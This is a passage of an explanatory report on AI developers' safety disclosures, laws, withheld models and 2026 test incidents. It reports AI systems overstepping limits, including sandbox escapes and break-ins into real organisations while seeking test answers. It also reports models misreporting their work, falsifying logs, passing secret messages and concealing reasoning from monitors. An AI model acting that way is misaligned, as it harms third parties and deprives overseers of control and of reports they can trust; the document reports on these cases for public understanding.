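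### What companies disclosed, and when

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company discloses some fact, such as the amount of computing power it used. The developers earned 62% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities but only 24% for risks and 26% for mitigations (steps taken to reduce risk). All ten scored some points on capabilities, but three scored none on risks. OpenAI scored 100% on capabilities, 57% on risks, 20% on training data and 14% on computing power for GPT-4, which matches what the company chose to put in its report.

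These percentages measure disclosure, so a company can score well on risk even if its model is dangerous. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) notes that open developers often lost points for mitigations because they had applied none and did not say so.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 95 |

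Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, a process in which each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The fall in 2025 also needs careful interpretation, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed many of the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The newcomers cannot account for the whole decline, since scores also fell at companies that had been scored before. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

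By then, companies usually reported tests of risk as well as capability. Wan and colleagues found that the reports were often of limited use to outsiders because companies left out details of their methods needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score highly by reproducing memorized answers, so this omission affects both capability and safety claims.

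Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the largest developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose much more, but it sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers may ask harder questions than chatbot users do.

Some reports in 2025 arrived late or never appeared. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would report the capabilities, limitations and risks of every significant new model they released to the public. The promise was voluntary and had no penalty attached. Several releases tested it and similar norms:

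- OpenAI began selling its Deep Research agent on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. It had described the first version as experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a safety pledge.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
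- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in the meantime.

OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1 is the most defensible, since a company that has already released a stronger model may learn little by repeating every test. But if the developer alone decides what counts as frontier, it can also decide when the norm applies. Google's explanation is weaker because labeling a model "experimental" does not protect the people who use it, and outsiders need the report most in the first weeks, before they have their own experience with the model.

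### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published arguments about its overall level of risk as well as system cards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The report puts the chance that such behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". It names its four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside it.

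In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The reviewers had apparently persuaded the company to revise its text, while conference ethics reviewers could rarely prove that they had prompted revisions.

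Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably stop some of the harm if these claims were wrong. It lists ways the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also contains a review by Claude. The company published a redacted version and kept a fuller one.

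METR published its review of that chapter on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, because they thought the models were mostly not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

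This matters because a safety argument that depends mainly on the models being weak will fail when Anthropic builds a stronger one, even if nothing else changes. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. These led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than readers would conclude from the public evidence.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not look for evidence missing from it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed, but such a right may discourage criticism even when a company doesn't use it.

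METR had much more access for another project, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is supposed to give a clear answer before a company feels pressure to continue, but informed people with similar evidence could not agree on whether this one had been crossed.

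Greater access also brought greater secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions and describe, at least in general terms, which important evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show rivals how to go faster, increasing the danger.

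His second reason resembles Nick Bostrom's concern about openness and competition, and it may well be right. But it favours the same choice as the commercial reason, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. METR saw the evidence and could at least report that the cuts were large.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms under which six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. The reviewers will still depend on the company for their access, and a company with worse results could decline to invite anyone.

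### What the law requires

Until recently, every one of these disclosures was voluntary. Three laws now require some of them, although one has not yet taken effect. They distinguish between information that a developer must publish and information that it must give only to officials:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers publish | What developers give officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents for the most powerful models |
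| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and reports on frontier models | A disclosure statement and reports of safety incidents |

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. It exempts many open models from the technical documentation requirements, but not those that pose a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

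A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that signs this chapter gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model, covering its tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so European officials may read a much fuller safety report than the public does. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on transparency, though companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

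California's law relies more on publication. A frontier developer, one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. For a model covered by the law, a delay like the one with Grok 4 would now be a breach. It is harder to say whether the law would require a report for GPT-4.1, because that would depend on how much computing power OpenAI had used and whether the model counted as new.

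SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety, but they must describe what they redacted and why, and keep the full text for five years. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

Each large developer writes the framework it must follow. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained in 2026 that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary policy and had no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate document as a way to keep flexibility. Amodei has a practical point, because companies will promise less if they can be fined for breaking any promise.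 But for the same reason, a law that enforces only what companies choose to write may encourage them to commit to less.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also gives the state's financial regulator what Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI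 Developers* (2026) calls broad power to write further rules, so New York could later require more than California does.

California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. If a model got around its developer's controls without hurting anyone, officials in both states could learn exactly how it happened. A public report might have to omit those details to avoid helping others repeat it. Customers and rival developers with similar controls might hear nothing unless officials warned them or the company chose to publish.

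## Withheld models and reported incidents in 2026

For several years after GPT-2, developers who worried about a model usually tested it, added safeguards and then released it. In April 2026, Anthropic went back to withholding. It published a long account of a new model but did not put it on general sale. OpenAI held back a model in September for a different reason. Over the summer, models the two companies were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers.

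### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April but withheld it, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one of the company's tests, using known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous best model. This skill could help defenders repair software, but it could also let criminals attack before the repairs were ready.

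This gave the delay a clearer purpose than OpenAI's had in 2019. Programmers can fix a flaw in a browser if they learn of it before attackers do, but there is no similar fix for readers' habit of trusting fluent prose. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, whereas Anthropic specifically feared that anyone with a credit card could obtain previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly all the world's important software.

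Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for repairing software with the model. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic limited the partners to cybersecurity work and promised up to $100 million in free use. Most of the named partners were large American technology companies. A small software maker outside the group could benefit from repairs to shared software but could not use the model to check its own code.

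Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. It wanted to document the model while it worked on safeguards for later ones. The card describes an early version that got out of a closed test environment and posted details of its escape on public websites. Anthropic called the finished model its best-behaved so far, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could do more damage because the model was so capable. It also admitted finding mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

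According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic did so at its own discretion, so a reader could not have predicted the decision from the policy. Its own staff, however, had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, and Anthropic described the model in a separate risk report as "used heavily" inside the company for coding and other tasks.

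The public waited nine weeks for a comparable model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and gave organisations that already had Mythos Preview access to Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic staged this release by the strength of its safeguards, whereas OpenAI had staged GPT-2's by the size of the model. Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards in version 5.1, letting all users look for flaws in source code but blocking other risky requests more cautiously because the model had become better at hacking.

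The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* reported that the Trump administration had earlier in 2026 blocked OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models, citing national security. The administration allowed the releases after the companies gave assurances about safety.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

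According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task in tests without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or misreported its actions. It also improved on a fault that OpenAI calls laziness, giving up less often than earlier models when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also override limits its user meant to keep.

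Restricted access would not have solved this problem, because a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults can cause harm even when its user means none. Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to move one patient's appointment. Such a model might move three other appointments to make room and then report only the one it was asked to move. A developer can guard against deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are, but that would not prevent this kind of harm.

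OpenAI seems to have judged the two dangers separately. In September it released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating its hacking ability "critical", meaning that with suitable tools the model could find new flaws and attack well-defended systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which suggests that the conduct problem began before version 6.1.

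After shelving the model, OpenAI planned to find out why its behaviour had worsened and to keep refining it for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* pointed out that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. That omission matters more than it would for a model whose main danger is misuse, since an agent that exceeds its authority could also do harm inside OpenAI.

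### Caution or marketing

Critics had accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt in 2019, and Anthropic later faced the same suspicion. Jack Clark, who explained the GPT-2 decision to Congress as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. By the summer of 2026, both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to look powerful.

The programmer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) on the day of the Mythos announcement. He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified in this case. He considered it a reasonable trade-off to make everyone else wait so that trusted teams could have extra time.

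Willison also checked an Anthropic researcher's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found the fix among OpenBSD's public notices for March, traced the change in the source code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old. This shows that the flaw was real and was fixed before Anthropic spoke about it, but not how much help the model had or whether it had found thousands of serious flaws, as Anthropic stated.

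Willison also cited maintainers of widely used software who had noticed a change in AI-written flaw reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said these reports had been obviously wrong or poor until about a month earlier, when good reports of real flaws began to arrive. He was describing reports from many AI tools, so his experience supports the claim that such tools had become good at finding flaws, but not that Mythos was far ahead of them. Government organisations and other outsiders tested Mythos before the announcement, but Anthropic decided how to use their results.

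Readers without access to Mythos Preview could not check most of the rest of its system card. On 8 April, Anthropic corrected the card by removing a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. The quotation came from an older model, and few people outside the company could have noticed the mistake.

OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing than Anthropic's, which advertised a strength. The day before a conference for its customers, OpenAI admitted that its newest model was worse than the last at following limits.

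### Mathematical results from models nobody else can use

Companies also publicised what their unreleased models could do in mathematics. An unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing an unreleased model's proofs for hundreds of problems. Business Today reported that employees considered such models far more capable than the ones on sale.

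Readers can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, most easily when the proof comes with Lean code. About 45% of OpenAI's papers included such code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. People have to check the rest by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, so public checking worked at least in that case.

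But a correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails, what each attempt cost or how much people helped. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is a remarkable result for problems that mathematicians had left open, but saying "the model solves open problems" leaves out that most of them led to no published result. Nobody outside the company can check the rate by choosing a hundred new problems and running the same test.

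Unreleased models therefore worsen the imbalance between talk of capability and talk of risk in one respect. The company can publish a model's finished proof, and experts can confirm it. But if the model misleads the people supervising it, the only evidence may be in the company's private records.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

Developers measure hacking ability by giving a model practice targets in a sandbox, usually without internet access. They often switch off the usual safeguards, because they want to know what the model could do without them. In 2026, several models got from these tests to real computers:

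| Disclosed | By whom | What happened | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent broke into its systems | The public, before anyone had said whose agent it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out that attack during a test | The public; OpenAI said it also contacted law enforcement and other authorities |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April | The testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, though one could not be reached; then the public |
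| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own test | Anthropic discussed the case publicly on 31 August |
| 25 September | OpenAI | A model in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, although it was supposed to work offline | The public, five days after the event |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to a test OpenAI was running. The OpenAI models had been trying to get the answers to that test. OpenAI's August technical report describes earlier signs of trouble, including agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. On 25 September, OpenAI said its monitoring had caught the newer problem within 15 minutes. It said it had stopped the training run about two and a half hours later and had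 paused similar work with its most powerful models.

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the incidents the next day. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. Nobody had noticed the incidents for up to three months, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

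Anthropic stressed how its case differed from OpenAI's. Its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left them connected. Its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, although an older one carried on. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. Constellation Research asked in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure reflected real worry or marketing. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for admitting to break-ins at three organisations, although a company does gain from describing its models as formidable and its response as prompt.

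Other developers said nothing at first. Meta later disclosed an incident, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Jeffrey Ladish, who studies the hacking abilities of AI, told Reuters he suspected that other leading companies had missed incidents or kept them quiet. Nobody can estimate the total, because the public list contains only the incidents that companies looked for, found and chose to announce, plus a few that victims or reporters uncovered.

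METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, published a report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, so they could explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

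Anthropic later agreed to broader terms with METR for an investigation of its own incidents. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also said its employees could share confidential information with the investigators.

### How regulators responded

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

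The reason is the law's definition, which New York and Illinois have copied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

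KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treated the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make a model deceive the company. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage.

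Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that the incident involved deception. The state had given its answer at least two weeks before that report appeared. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition, which is that a developer has to report an incident only if it involved deception, but officials need the report to learn whether it did.

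They suggested a wider duty to report, with light requirements for most events and stronger ones for the most serious. For a fast-moving incident, a company could send a short notice first and a full account later, so that engineers still trying to stop an attack would not have to spend the day writing to officials.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted its proposal, which would require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could compromise another organisation's confidential information. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the bill would have covered the July attack, though as a candidate for Congress he had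 a reason to make the claim. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats changed.

A stronger reporting duty would not necessarily inform the public. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests, and legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy may be sensible when the details would help an attacker, but it also prevents independent researchers from examining the incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advised California to ensure that the government, at least, receives enough information about serious incidents.

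After the disclosures, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, and members of Congress demanded records from the company with little success. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A federal order of June 2026 had already created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. That scheme might have missed the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only.

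### Employees as a source of warnings

If a company doesn't report a problem, the public may depend on someone inside to report it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

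The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. The last request was the hardest for companies to accept, because the employee would decide whether those channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to know. The signatories agreed that trade secrets deserved protection.

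SB 53 has met some of these requests in California since January 2026. The bill as passed prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who discovers a danger while doing something else may fall outside it. This part of the law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not those who talk to journalists.

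More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies nevertheless spoke publicly in the summer of 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so his employees probably risked little by adding their names. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign but said that the industry might have to slow down.

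On 24 November, Axios published a more serious account based on more than two dozen sources. It reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their strongest internal models could not be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, the sources described models that concealed how they reached an answer or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The models had sometimes been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

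OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In their reported responses, neither company disputed what the employees had said about the models. Representative Greg Casar said the American people should hear from the employees directly.

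The sources were anonymous, and readers could not examine the tests they described. People with strong fears may also have been more willing to talk. But the account is consistent with earlier evidence. METR and Redwood Research had found falsified logs, and OpenAI had admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate reports of its own work. The account adds most about the behavior of models that the companies have not described, which is also what outsiders are least able to check.

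### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

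The events of July are good evidence that alerts between companies can help. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and within another day found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had warned other developers in May about its agents' behaviour, they might have checked their own tests two months earlier.

The Paris Call would not have set a deadline for that warning, so if a signatory took two months to share an alert, other signatories would find it hard to show that it had broken its promise. Computer security researchers dealt with slow software makers by setting a date and publishing the flaw when it passed. Nobody can do the same to an AI company whose incident is still secret, unless the victim or an employee reveals it.

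## Security flaws found by AI and the disclosure dispute of 2026

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on finding someone who can fix a flaw and giving them time to do it. In 2026, AI models found software flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Models also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which no single company could fix for everyone.

### What Project Glasswing found

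Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations that maintain important software use its withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

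Most of the partners' findings remain private until users are safe. The more detailed figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them. By 22 May, the more serious ones had reached these stages:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
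| The checkers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers also confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They and Anthropic rejected about 9% of the flaws they examined and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to turn out to be serious. That estimate depends on the unchecked flaws resembling the checked ones, which they may not if the checkers began with the most convincing cases.

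Anthropic sent some reports before anyone had checked them, which some maintainers had asked for, so the table is not a simple sequence. These reports covered 1,129 unchecked flaws, 175 of which the model rated high or critical.

Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent and still within the usual 90-day window. Anthropic probably also missed some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them. Of the 75 patches it knew about, 65 had public notices, so outsiders could examine those cases without relying on Anthropic's word.

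### Why checking and repair fell behind

A model could search a thousand programs at once, but people still had to confirm each flaw, explain it to the maintainers and approve a fix. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving large numbers of poor reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

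Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If a volunteer who maintains a program alone receives 20 reports on the same day and repairs one flaw every two weeks, 14 will remain after 90 days. If the researcher keeps to the 90-day deadline, attackers will learn about those 14 while users are still exposed. If the researcher waits, someone with a similar model may find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

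Disclosure deadlines like Project Zero's put pressure on companies that prefer to wait, but they don't give volunteers more time to fix flaws. Organisations that repaired their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, without having to contact anyone else.

In its June announcement, Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It promised to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. This should save time, but someone still has to check that each patch works, and users still have to install it.

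Checking is harder still when the finding is mathematical. In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). According to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, the model took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

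The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) pointed out in his blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* that anyone can run the code to check an attack that recovers a real key, but an attack that is only somewhat faster in theory is much harder to check. A proof in Lean helps only if its author has stated the right theorem.

The HAWK result still fitted the older rules fairly well, because the scheme had designers to notify and no one depended on it yet. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing. HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to stay equally secure, and Anthropic noted that this removed much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it from the US government's selection process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

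### Proving possession with a hash

The cryptographic hash that Partnership on AI suggested for delayed papers also lets a researcher later prove that they knew about a secret flaw. A hash function always turns the same text into the same short string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that share it.

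The procedure has four steps, where *H* is the hash function:

1. The researcher writes a report, *m*, and chooses a long random number, *r*, called a salt.
2. The researcher joins the two, calculates *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*) and publishes only *h*.
3. When users are safe, the researcher publishes *r* and *m*.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is *h*, the report existed when the researcher published the hash, and nobody has changed it since.

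The salt prevents guessing. If a researcher hashed only the name of a faulty program, an attacker could hash the names of 10,000 popular programs in moments and look for a match. With a random 128-bit salt, the attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each name.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper about encryption. On 29 November, he posted an unsalted hash of its title. Somebody had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to a timeline by Mowshowitz.

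A hash proves only that a text existed by a certain date. The finding in the text could still be false, and a dishonest researcher could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal the one that turned out to be right. Defenders also can't use the hash to decide what to repair.

### What the lattice papers found

The paper whose title Hoskinson had hashed was about post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break older codes such as RSA, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures.

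Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot on a sheet of graph paper is easy. In hundreds of dimensions, problems like this become extremely hard, and cryptographers can design a code so that breaking it would mean solving one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make the codes more efficient. An attacker might find a way to exploit these patterns. Codes based on unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker fewer patterns to work with.

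Unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that does exploit them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who serve as individuals, assessed the method. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the method's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth.

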